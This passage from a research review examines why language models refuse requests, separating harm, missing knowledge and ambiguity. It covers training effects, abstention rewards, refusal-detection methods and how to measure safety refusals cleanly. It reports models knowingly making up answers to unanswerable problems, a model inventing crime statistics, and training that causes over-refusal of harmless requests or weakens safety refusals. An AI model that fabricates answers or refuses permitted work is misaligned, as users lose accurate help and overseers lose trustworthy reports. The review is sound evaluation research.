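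| Qwen2.5 7B | Mixture | 64 | 62 | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 71 | 48 | 68 | 57 | 83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Knowledge, then safety | 70 | 52 | 67 | 73 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Safety, then knowledge | 60 | 45 | 44 | 92 | 84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Mixture | 62 | 46 | 43 | 65 | 36 |

All three models kept their general ability when they were first taught to refuse questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. The reverse order damaged that ability, most severely in Llama, whose GSM8K score fell from 66% to 35%. The reverse order also produced the most refusals of harmful requests, but it led to refusals of between 66% and 84% of the harmless requests that resembled them.

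Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses answering in general before knowledge training can make refusals more selective. A simpler explanation is that the last stage has the most influence. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the Llama and Qwen models that finished with safety training behaved much like those that had only safety training. Those that finished with knowledge training refused more often than the knowledge-only versions. Gemma doesn't fit this explanation, because its refusal rate was at least 69% after either kind of training alone but 32% after knowledge training followed by safety training. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the order effect needs to be replicated on newer models before anyone treats it as a rule.

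### When training rewards answers

CRaFT reduces false statements by teaching a model to decline. Other methods try to make the model's answers more truthful, and these can have the opposite effect on safety refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues tested two such methods on Llama 3 8B. Both improved factual accuracy but also made the model comply with more harmful requests. The team traced the increase in compliance to components that contribute to both false answers and refusals.

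These methods may have made the model more willing to answer as well as more truthful. The paper's example of a "truthful" reply gives crime rates for six groups, and four of the six contain the digits 444, so the model probably invented them.

Even training that has nothing to do with refusal can weaken it. After Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmless commonsense questions, it gave unsafe replies to between 3% and 9% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, depending on the type of fine-tuning, up from 0.8%. They then identified features associated with refusing and removed the part of each training update that would have changed those features. With this change, accuracy on the commonsense questions rose from 46% to 83%, and the rate of unsafe replies was 0.6%.

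Reasoning training also rewards answers. It teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before replying, usually by rewarding correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how this training affects models' responses to questions that have no definite answer. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. One gives the dose of a medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. Others have false premises, unknown answers or outdated answers. The benchmark does not cover safety refusals.

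The team tested 20 models, all now outdated. Model size made almost no difference to abstention, even between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. In two comparisons between a reasoning model and the ordinary model it came from, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Letting models reason for longer generally improved their accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

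Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of the open model Tülu 3 saved after each stage of post-training. Instruction fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, but abstention fell sharply during instruction fine-tuning on questions with a missing detail, such as the one about the dog. The team suspects that the training data contained few such questions. If so, a model can learn to abstain for one reason while getting worse at abstaining for another. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention.

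In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models, several newer than those in AbstentionBench. The reasoning models again had more trouble abstaining, relative to how well they answered. Pan and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B chose its refusals equally well with and without reasoning, but this doesn't contradict the result, because switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training.

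A reasoning model may detect that a problem is unsolvable and still answer it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted five models while they reasoned about unsolvable mathematics problems. Some models failed by reasoning until they ran out of space. In more than half of these cases, the model would answer "I don't know" if the researchers stopped it and asked for an answer. By the end of the reasoning, a classifier trained on the models' activations could usually tell solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. When interrupted, the models could often explain the flaw, but this is weaker evidence that they had recognized it because the researchers had asked them why the problem was unanswerable.

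### Teaching reasoning models to hold back

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics problems and found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. If rewards for answers caused this drop, changing the rewards might reverse it. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made, for example, by removing or obscuring a necessary detail. A model earned a point only if it said "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem or answered one of the others correctly.

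This repaired most of the damage in three of the models, but the fourth and smallest barely learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems. The training also carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens live. But every answerable question in the study's tests was mathematical, so the results can't show whether the models had begun to refuse ordinary factual questions.

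The reward itself favors some over-refusal. Suppose a model thinks that a problem is unanswerable with probability *u*, and that it would solve the problem with probability *s* if an answer exists. "I don't know" is worth *u* points on average, and an attempt is worth (1 − *u*)*s*. Declining is therefore better when

*u* > *s*/(1 + *s*)

If the model is certain to solve any answerable version (*s* = 1), it should decline only when *u* is above 50%. If it has a one in four chance of solving an answerable version, it should decline when *u* is above 20%. A model that learned this rule would decline some hard problems that have answers. Accuracy fell most, by 3 to 10 points, on AMC 23, a set of competition problems. This fits the calculation, although the set has only 40 problems.

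The reward also required the exact words "I don't know". Some of the altered problems were ambiguous or incomplete. Asking about the missing detail would have been a better reply to these, but it would have received no reward. This kind of training teaches a model to respond to an ambiguous question with the same words it uses when it lacks knowledge.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead rewarded models for stopping soon after they noticed that something was missing. If a model's reasoning has *n* sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence *k*, the reward is

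*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*A* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

where *A* is 1 if the final reply is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly declines. It earns about 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences, but only about 0.63 if it continues to 40.

Abstention improved by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's results section (14.7% according to its abstract), and the reasoning became 44% shorter. But a reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, so the improvement may have come mainly from training on unanswerable questions, with the new reward shortening the reasoning. A plain penalty for length reduced accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points, compared with 3 for the new reward.

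*AbstentionOPSD* used far less data. The researchers gave one copy of a model a short instruction to abstain from unanswerable questions, then trained another copy to reply the same way without the instruction. They trained for ten updates on a single problem about the cost of a phone call, with the initial rate missing. In Qwen3-4B, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 86%. When they repeated the training with the initial rate restored, the improvement disappeared. Five short examples without any mathematics worked nearly as well as the phone call problem, averaging 77%.

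Before this training, the model often detected the gap, but it still made up answers to 42.7% of the unanswerable questions where its reasoning mentioned a problem. Training reduced this rate to 4.5%.

The table compares these remedies. The method from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* involves no training. It monitors the model's activations and prompts the model to abstain when they indicate an unanswerable question.

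| Remedy | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions | Wrongly refused questions | Check on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: 10% unanswerable problems (three larger models) | From 0–9% to 70–99% | Between 8 points lower and 2 higher | Not counted separately | None |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues: monitoring (harder of two tests) | From 17–54% to 61–78% | Between 2.5 points lower and 0.7 higher | Not counted separately | None |
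| Tsvilodub and colleagues: reward for stopping early | Up 17.5 points on average | 3 points lower | Not counted separately | None |
| *AbstentionOPSD*: one example (Qwen3-4B) | From 47% to 86% | 3.5 points lower | From 0% to 3.2% | Harmful requests refused: from 93.8% to 98.4% |

Only *AbstentionOPSD* both reports wrongly refused questions and tests safety. Its safety test used only 128 prompts, in pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The reported percentages are consistent with an increase from 60 to 63 refusals out of 64 harmful requests. The model refused none of the 64 harmless requests, but its true refusal rate on such requests could still be as high as about 5%. The result is good evidence against a collapse in safety refusals but can't rule out a small change in either direction.

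The researchers also warn that longer training on the one example made models decline difficult science questions more often, even though those questions had answers. They think the models treated their own lack of knowledge as if the question were missing information. If so, training models to refuse ambiguous questions also made them refuse more often when they didn't know the answer.

### Training by category

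These methods mostly teach one general habit of holding back. Another approach is to tell the model during training which kind of problem each request has. CoCoNot, the dataset that Ai2 released in 2024, divides requests into five categories:

- incomplete requests, which lack a detail or rest on a false premise;
- unsupported requests, which the model has no means of carrying out, such as transcribing a recording;
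- indeterminate requests, which have no agreed answer;
- humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person, such as a question about its childhood;
- unsafe requests.

CoCoNot's training examples pair each request with a suitable response, so a model can learn to correct a false premise and decline an unsafe request. The dataset also contains contrast examples, which resemble the requests to refuse but should be answered. Ai2 found that directly fine-tuning an existing assistant on the data could cause over-refusal and reduce general ability. Training a small set of added parameters struck a better balance between refusing when appropriate and avoiding these problems.

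*Refusal Tokens* (2024) went further by training a model on responses that each began with a marker, which meant either "answer" or a specific category of refusal. The trained model first gives each marker a probability, and the developer can change one category's refusal rate without retraining by setting a threshold for that category. Suppose the model gives 65% to "answer", 30% to "incomplete" and 5% to "unsafe". It refuses the request as incomplete if the threshold for that category is 25%, but answers if the threshold is 50%.

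In tests on CoCoNot, blocking a category's marker gave control over refusals of that type. This is more selective than the steering that Joad and colleagues tested, where nearly every direction raised refusals in general. But markers don't stop training on one type of refusal from affecting others. Training a model to refuse time-related questions could make it refuse other types of question too, though adding contrast examples limited this effect.

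Both studies used models that are now old. Later research has looked more at what category training does inside a model. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) builds on another 2026 study, which fine-tuned a model with category markers and obtained internal directions that matched the categories. It reports that steering Gemma 2 9B can change the register, or style of wording, of a refusal. Neither result shows that developers can train each kind of refusal independently. Contrast examples and better wording may help limit unwanted spread, since *Refuse without Refusal* reduced over-refusal by training on reasons for refusing without the stock refusal sentence.

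### Measured and assumed effects

Models refuse some questions as ambiguous because the questions are incomplete, so the experiments with missing details show how training for this kind of refusal affects refusals over missing knowledge and harmful prompts. The table compares these experiments with Son and colleagues' results.

| Trained to refuse | Effect on ambiguity refusals | Effect on knowledge refusals | Effect on safety refusals |
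|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete questions | (the aim) | Some evidence: more refusals of hard science questions | One small test: no sign of damage |
| Questions beyond the model's knowledge | Not measured | (the aim) | More refusals of harmful requests, and in two of three models of harmless lookalikes |
| Harmful requests | Not measured | More refusals of trivia, many at the expense of correct answers | (the aim) |

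Both missing measurements concern ambiguity. Researchers could make them by giving Son and colleagues' knowledge-only and safety-only models ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and the clear rewrites, then counting refusals and clarifying questions separately. A model that had only become more likely to refuse in general would refuse more of both versions, while one that had become better at detecting ambiguity would change its replies mainly to the ambiguous questions.

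Practice with incomplete mathematics problems is also only assumed to help with questions that have several readings. *AbstentionOPSD* tested its models on questions with information removed, which leaves a gap the models can notice, whereas the *Casino Royale* question looks complete.

Son and colleagues suggest that general training in refusal may affect both knowledge and safety refusals, and that knowledge refusals may also need further training of their own. They say they haven't tested this. Tsvilodub and colleagues think their reward could extend to safety if a judge model looked for reasoning about norms instead of missing information, but they haven't tried it. The studies that found weaker abstention after reasoning training didn't include harmful requests, so they don't show whether the same training weakens safety refusals.

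## Separating the causes in a study of harmful-prompt refusals

Researchers often measure a model's safety by giving it harmful prompts and counting how many it refuses. But a model can refuse a harmful prompt for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, if a user asks for John Smith's home address, the model may refuse because it doesn't know the address or which John Smith the user means. If the count includes such refusals, they can distort later steps, such as comparing two models or computing a refusal direction.

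### Counting refusals

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts, 60 because of the harm and 20 because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Its developer then makes it more likely to guess, which halves the knowledge refusals and doesn't change the safety refusals. The model now refuses 60 + 10 = 70 prompts. The total refusal rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, although the model refuses as many prompts for safety as before. Anyone who treats the total as a safety rate will wrongly conclude that the change damaged the model's safety training.

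A study that counts only total refusals can also miss a real change. If safety refusals fell from 60 to 50 and knowledge refusals rose from 20 to 30, the total would stay at 80. Son and colleagues found that knowledge training also raised refusals of harmful requests, but they didn't separate the refusals by reason, so part of the increase could come from models that had learned to say they didn't know.

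In the first example, the model answers ten more harmful prompts. The total refusal rate is therefore relevant to what a malicious user could obtain, at least if the answers are correct, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the safety training still works.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent's inability can look like safety. It tested models on 110 malicious tasks, along with variations on them, and scored how much of each task the agent completed. Two models that are now old scored low, Gemini 1.0 Pro at 7.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 13.5%. On the tasks they didn't refuse, Gemini scored 29.3% and Claude 91.0%. Both models refused most of the tasks, but Gemini's score was also low because it did poorly on the rest.

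The problem is probably smaller for direct questions to a chatbot than the invented figures suggest. In nine of the models that Li and colleagues tested on harmful prompts, lack of ability was the stated reason for at most 4% of refusals. The problem could be much larger for agents that depend on tools, for requests about private individuals, and for obscure questions on sensitive topics.

### Detecting a refusal

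Researchers have to find refusals before they can sort them by cause. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing AI applications, describes three common methods. Phrase matching searches a reply for expressions such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A refusal classifier is a model trained specifically to recognize refusals. A judge model is given written instructions for deciding whether a reply is a refusal.

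Three studies from 2026 compared such methods with human labels:

| Study | Replies | Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) | 200 replies from 32 models | Phrase matching | 77.5% |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | The same replies | Judge model fine-tuned for the SORRY-Bench safety test | 90.0% |
| Joad and colleagues | Replies to XSTest prompts | Phrase matching | 90.0% |
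| Joad and colleagues | The same replies | WildGuard classifier | 96.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Replies to harmful prompts | GPT-5.5 as judge | 95% |

The figures from Joad and colleagues are somewhat flattering because they cover only replies that the human annotators agreed on. The replies they disagreed on were mostly partial answers, which are probably hard for a program to classify too.

Phrase matching can badly distort a refusal rate, even at 77.5% accuracy. The annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* labelled 94 of the 200 replies (47%) as refusals. Phrase matching missed 41 of these and wrongly flagged four other replies, so it would have given a rate of 28.5%. The fine-tuned judge would have given 50%. Most of the missed refusals used indirect language. Because newer models rely less on stock phrases, phrase matching could make a new model look less safe than an old one that refuses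 equally often.

Phrase matching can also mislabel other replies as refusals. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) told models not to begin an answer with "I cannot". Some small models, all now outdated, copied those words from the instructions and continued with random text. The researchers didn't count these replies as refusals, but a simple phrase search would have.

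*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) still uses phrase matching to measure over-refusal because it is easy to reproduce and because earlier work found that it came close to human judgments on XSTest and OKTest. The paper warns against using a harm classifier such as Llama Guard 3 instead, because these classifiers judge whether a reply is unsafe, and a needless refusal is safe. In its tests on fine-tuned models, Llama Guard 3 usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did. But phrase matching works poorly on models that haven't yet learned the standard wording of refusals. For a model without instruction training, it gave an over-refusal rate of 0.4%, compared with 3.2% from Llama Guard 3.

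### Different rules for the same reply

Even when accurate, most of these methods only determine whether a reply is a refusal. Whether they also count replies unrelated to harm depends on their written rules. Andriushchenko and colleagues told their judge model not to count "a refusal message that mentions incomplete information from some tools or technical issues". An agent that gives up because a search returned nothing therefore doesn't raise the safety figure. The researchers also told the agents not to ask follow-up questions, which should keep most clarifying questions out of the results.

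Feng, Minegishi and colleagues used a version of this judge in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), alongside judges for two other safety tests, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents that can search for information, has a narrower rule. It counts a refusal as a safety refusal only if the model objects that the request is harmful, illegal, unethical or otherwise disallowed. The table shows how the four rules would apply to three possible replies to a request for John Smith's address.

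| Rule | "Which John Smith do you mean?" | "I have no information about him." | "I can't assist with that." |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Probably not a refusal | Not a refusal if the tools lacked the information | Refusal |
| SORRY-Bench, as adapted by Feng and colleagues | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| StrongREJECT | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| *Before Retrieval Begins* | Not a safety refusal | Not a safety refusal | Unclear, because the reply gives no reason |

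The SORRY-Bench rule counts a clarifying question without further help as a refusal. The StrongREJECT rule counts any reply with no specific, useful information as a refusal. Both rules make sense for measuring how much help a malicious user gets, but a model that became better at noticing ambiguity, and so asked more clarifying questions, would appear to have become safer. Refusal rates from tests with different rules are therefore not comparable, even if the same judge model applies the rules.

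A third category for ambiguous replies can keep clarifying questions from being counted as compliance or refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to label 7,376 replies, along with 2,000 from another model, as complying, refusing or ambiguous. If a harmless prompt lacks something the model needs, such as the text to classify, a reply that only asks for it is labelled ambiguous. A vague reply with no useful content counts as a refusal.

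### Labeling the reason

Rules like these can keep some irrelevant replies out of a safety count, but researchers who want to know why a model refused need to label the reason separately. In 2024, the best judge model that von Recum and colleagues tested chose the same reason as the human majority only about half the time. In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 chose the same reason as the human label in 72 of 77 refusals. Judge models have improved, but the newer task was also easier because it had four broad categories instead of sixteen.

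*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying image. A judge model, Qwen3.5, sorted the replies into attempted answers and three kinds of refusal. Evidence-based refusals cited a problem such as missing visual evidence, a false premise or an unclear reference. Safety refusals called the request harmful or disallowed, and generic refusals gave neither kind of reason.

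The researchers then added an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones normally. The questions were harmless, so the instruction shouldn't have increased refusals. The table shows the number of replies of each kind when the instruction came before the question.

| Model | Safety instruction | Attempted answers | Evidence-based refusals | Safety refusals | Generic refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
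| InternVL3-2B | No | 775 | 77 | 0 | 48 |
| InternVL3-2B | Yes | 656 | 144 | 12 | 88 |
| InternVL3-8B | No | 661 | 168 | 0 | 71 |
| InternVL3-8B | Yes | 604 | 174 | 1 | 121 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 588 | 220 | 0 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 602 | 209 | 6 | 83 |

InternVL3-2B refused 119 more questions with the instruction. More than half of the additional refusals cited the evidence, and only 12 refusals mentioned safety. The instruction seems to have made the model more reluctant to answer in general, rather than causing it to treat harmless questions as dangerous. In InternVL3-8B, 50 of the 57 additional refusals were generic, so we can't tell from the labels what caused them.

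A stable refusal rate can hide changes in individual replies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but 21.8% of its replies changed category. The model stopped refusing 7.9% of the questions, began refusing 6.3%, and refused another 7.6% both times but with a different category of refusal. Suresh and colleagues found this by comparing the replies to each question before and after the change.

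The judge also flagged mixed replies, which both refuse and attempt an answer. These made up at most about 9% of replies from the original models but up to 33% after some kinds of further training. A phrase search would count many of them as refusals.

These categories don't fully separate the three causes, since a refusal over an unclear reference gets the same label as one over missing evidence. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) made finer distinctions in *RefusalBench*. They started with questions that leading models could answer from a supporting text, then altered the question or the text to introduce one of six problems, including ambiguity, contradiction, missing information and a false premise. A model had to either answer or refuse by choosing the code for the right reason. Some alterations were mild enough that the model should still have answered.

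The team tested more than 30 models, all from 2025 or earlier. When each question came with one document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%.

Noticing a problem and identifying it turned out to be separate skills. With one document, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it named the right reason in 54.1% of cases. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, an error that a test counting only correct refusals would have missed.

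The models often chose "missing information" when the question had a different problem, and ambiguity was among the problems they most often mislabeled this way. With one document, they chose "missing information" about a quarter of the time, although it was correct in at most about one in six cases. A judge model that sorts refusals by their stated reason would therefore misclassify some that were caused by ambiguity. Knowing how the researchers altered each question helps catch such errors. The test has no harmful prompts, so it can't show how often models give the wrong reason for a safety refusal.

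### Choosing the harmless prompts

Many studies take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another, so the two sets can also differ in topic, length and grammar. To test how much this matters, Itai and colleagues computed one set of directions from pairs of prompts that shared a template. For the other set, they took the two sides from separate sources, such as AdvBench for harmful instructions and Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, for harmless ones. For missing knowledge, they compared questions about a fictional world with real questions typed into Google. The ambiguous and clear questions both came from AmbigQA but were unrelated to each other.

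The researchers tested the same-template and separate-source directions on the same prompts. The same-template directions had larger effects for all three causes, whether the researchers added or subtracted them. They also had a noticeable effect at strengths where the separate-source directions did little. This held with and without written reasoning.

A likely explanation is that part of each separate-source direction reflects differences between the datasets, so a push of a given strength moves the model less along the part that affects refusals. However, the test prompts came from the same templates as the first set of directions, which may have given those directions an advantage. Testing both versions on prompts from a third source would settle this. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their directions on other kinds of data.

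Matched prompts also make behavioral tests more informative. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote each malicious task as a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, they changed a request to order a fake passport from a seller on the dark web into a request to report a lost passport to a consulate. If an agent can't complete the harmless version, its failure on the harmful one is weak evidence of safety.

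A control that is too easy can miss over-refusal. Suresh and colleagues checked for over-refusal by asking models to describe an image, and none refused, even after further training had raised refusals of unanswerable questions above 90%. This request is so unlike the test questions that the result can't show whether the models would refuse a difficult question that the image does answer. The researchers note that this kind of check doesn't cover every answerable question.

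### When a direction mixes two causes

A refusal direction also changes if some of the "harmful" prompts produce knowledge refusals. Let *s* be the direction for prompts refused for harm and *k* the direction for prompts refused because the model doesn't know the answer, both computed with the same harmless average. If a share *f* of the harmful set belongs to the second group, the measured direction is

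*d* = (1 − *f*)*s* + *f* *k*

Assume that *s* and *k* both have a length of 1 and are unrelated, so that *s* · *k* = 0. The length of *d* is then √((1 − *f*)² + *f*²), and the cosine similarities are

cos(*d*, *s*) = (1 − *f*) / √((1 − *f*)² + *f*²)

cos(*d*, *k*) = *f* / √((1 − *f*)² + *f*²)

In the invented example, 20 of the 80 refusals were knowledge refusals, so *f* = 0.25 and the length of *d* is √(0.5625 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.79. The measured direction therefore has a similarity of 0.75/0.79 ≈ 0.95 with the true safety direction and 0.25/0.79 ≈ 0.32 with the knowledge direction.

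The measured direction looks almost purely related to safety because its similarity to the safety direction is 0.95, but its 0.32 similarity to the knowledge direction could mislead a researcher comparing safety with knowledge. The true similarity between the two in this example is zero, yet 0.32 is larger than the 0.19 that Itai and colleagues found between them, and within the range that Lim and colleagues reported for safety and abstention. Steering along the mixed direction would also push the model along the knowledge direction, so some cross-effects between the causes could come from the choice of prompts.

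The false similarity with knowledge depends on the assumptions. If *s* is twice as long as *k*, it falls to 0.16. If the model also registers the harm in the prompts it doesn't know how to answer, the measured direction is *s* + 0.25*k*, and the false similarity is 0.24. If only 4% of the harmful prompts are refused for lack of knowledge, the highest share that Li and colleagues found for lack of ability in those nine models, it is 0.04. Under the original assumptions, that share would have to be about 16% to produce a false similarity of 0.19. Nothing suggests that it was that high in Itai and colleagues' study, but their judge didn't record the reasons for refusals, so the possibility can't be ruled out from their data.

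Having the same share of knowledge refusals in both sets can remove the problem. If a quarter of the harmless prompts are also refused for missing knowledge, the calculation becomes 0.75*s* + 0.25*k* − 0.25*k* = 0.75*s*, which points exactly in the safety direction.

### A procedure for separating the causes

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Give each harmful prompt a harmless partner from the same template that requires similar knowledge. If the model can't answer the partner, it may lack the knowledge for the harmful prompt too.
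2. Add two groups of harmless controls, one of ambiguous questions and one of questions about invented things. Each control also needs a partner that the model should answer.
3. Record whether each reply withholds the answer. Then decide separately whether it cites harm, missing knowledge or an unclear question, so that a reply can have two labels or none. Flag replies that both refuse and answer.
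4. Have at least two people label a sample of the replies independently, and report their agreement on each cause as well as on whether the reply is a refusal.
5. Report the rate for each cause next to the total, and count how many individual prompts changed category.
6. Compute the safety direction only from prompts that the model refuses for harm alone. Then repeat the calculation with all refused prompts to see how much the others change it.

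Separate yes-or-no questions are useful in the third step because annotators may choose only one label even when they can choose two. Von Recum and colleagues allowed several labels for each refusal but suspected that their annotators strongly tended to pick just one.

The rates in the fifth step should be shares of all the harmful prompts. In the invented example, the model refuses 60 of 100 prompts for harm both before and after the change. If the researchers left the knowledge refusals out of the total, the rate of refusals for harm would fall from 60 out of 80 (75%) to 60 out of 90 (67%), and safety would again seem to have declined.

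The controls help to explain a fall in refusals of harmful prompts. The table shows what one would expect from four simple causes.

| What changed in the model | Ambiguous, harmless questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Only its safety refusals weakened | No change | No change |
| It became readier to answer everything | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| It began to guess when it didn't know | Little change | Fewer refusals |
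| It learned facts it had lacked | Little change | No change |

Questions about invented things are useful here because training data can't supply true answers to them. If a model refuses fewer of these questions, it is guessing more. The second pattern is harder to interpret than the others, because steering experiments suggest that weakening safety refusals can itself affect other kinds of refusal.

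Separating the causes requires more prompts and more labeling. A rate of 20% measured on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a study large enough to measure total refusals may be too small to compare the causes.

### Overlapping causes and refusals without reasons

Many requests give a model more than one cause to refuse, so researchers can give a refusal two labels when the model states both reasons. If it declines to give John Smith's address because it doesn't have the address and because sharing it would invade his privacy, the refusal counts toward both rates. The rates will then add up to more than the total refusal rate, which is fine as long as the researchers say so. Double labels don't help with a bare "I can't assist with that", which gives no reason.

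Refusals that give no reason are a more serious difficulty. Newer chatbots usually explain why they decline a harmful prompt, but without any added instruction, between 29% and 38% of the refusals that Suresh and colleagues recorded were generic. Researchers shouldn't assume that such a refusal is about safety just because the prompt is harmful. The AgentHarm rule in effect relies on this assumption, because it counts short refusals that give no reason.

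Reporting a range is more honest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts. It cites only harm in 45 cases, only missing knowledge in 10, both in 5, and no reason in 20. The rate of safety refusals is then between 50% and 70%. If a change to the model lowers the range to between 30% and 40%, safety refusals have fallen among these prompts, provided that the stated reasons are true. If the new range is between 45% and 60%, it overlaps the old one, so the labels don't show whether safety refusals have fallen.

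Researchers can narrow down the possible causes of a refusal by changing one feature of the prompt at a time. Suppose a model refuses a request for John Smith's address. They could specify which John Smith they mean, then add a document that contains his address. If the model still refuses, neither ambiguity nor missing knowledge is a likely reason. They could also ask for the address of a public library whose address the model has learned. An answer would suggest that the model doesn't refuse all address requests. The method can also help check the reasons stated in a refusal, which can be false. It isn't conclusive, because a long document may affect the reply in other ways, and a reason sufficient to make the model refuse the new prompt may not have caused the original refusal.

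It would be circular to sort the bare refusals by the model's activations instead, for example by whether each prompt lies closer to the safety direction or the knowledge direction, and then use the sorted prompts to show that the two directions differ. To avoid this, researchers would need to compute the directions from prompts whose cause of refusal is known, then check the sorting on other such prompts.
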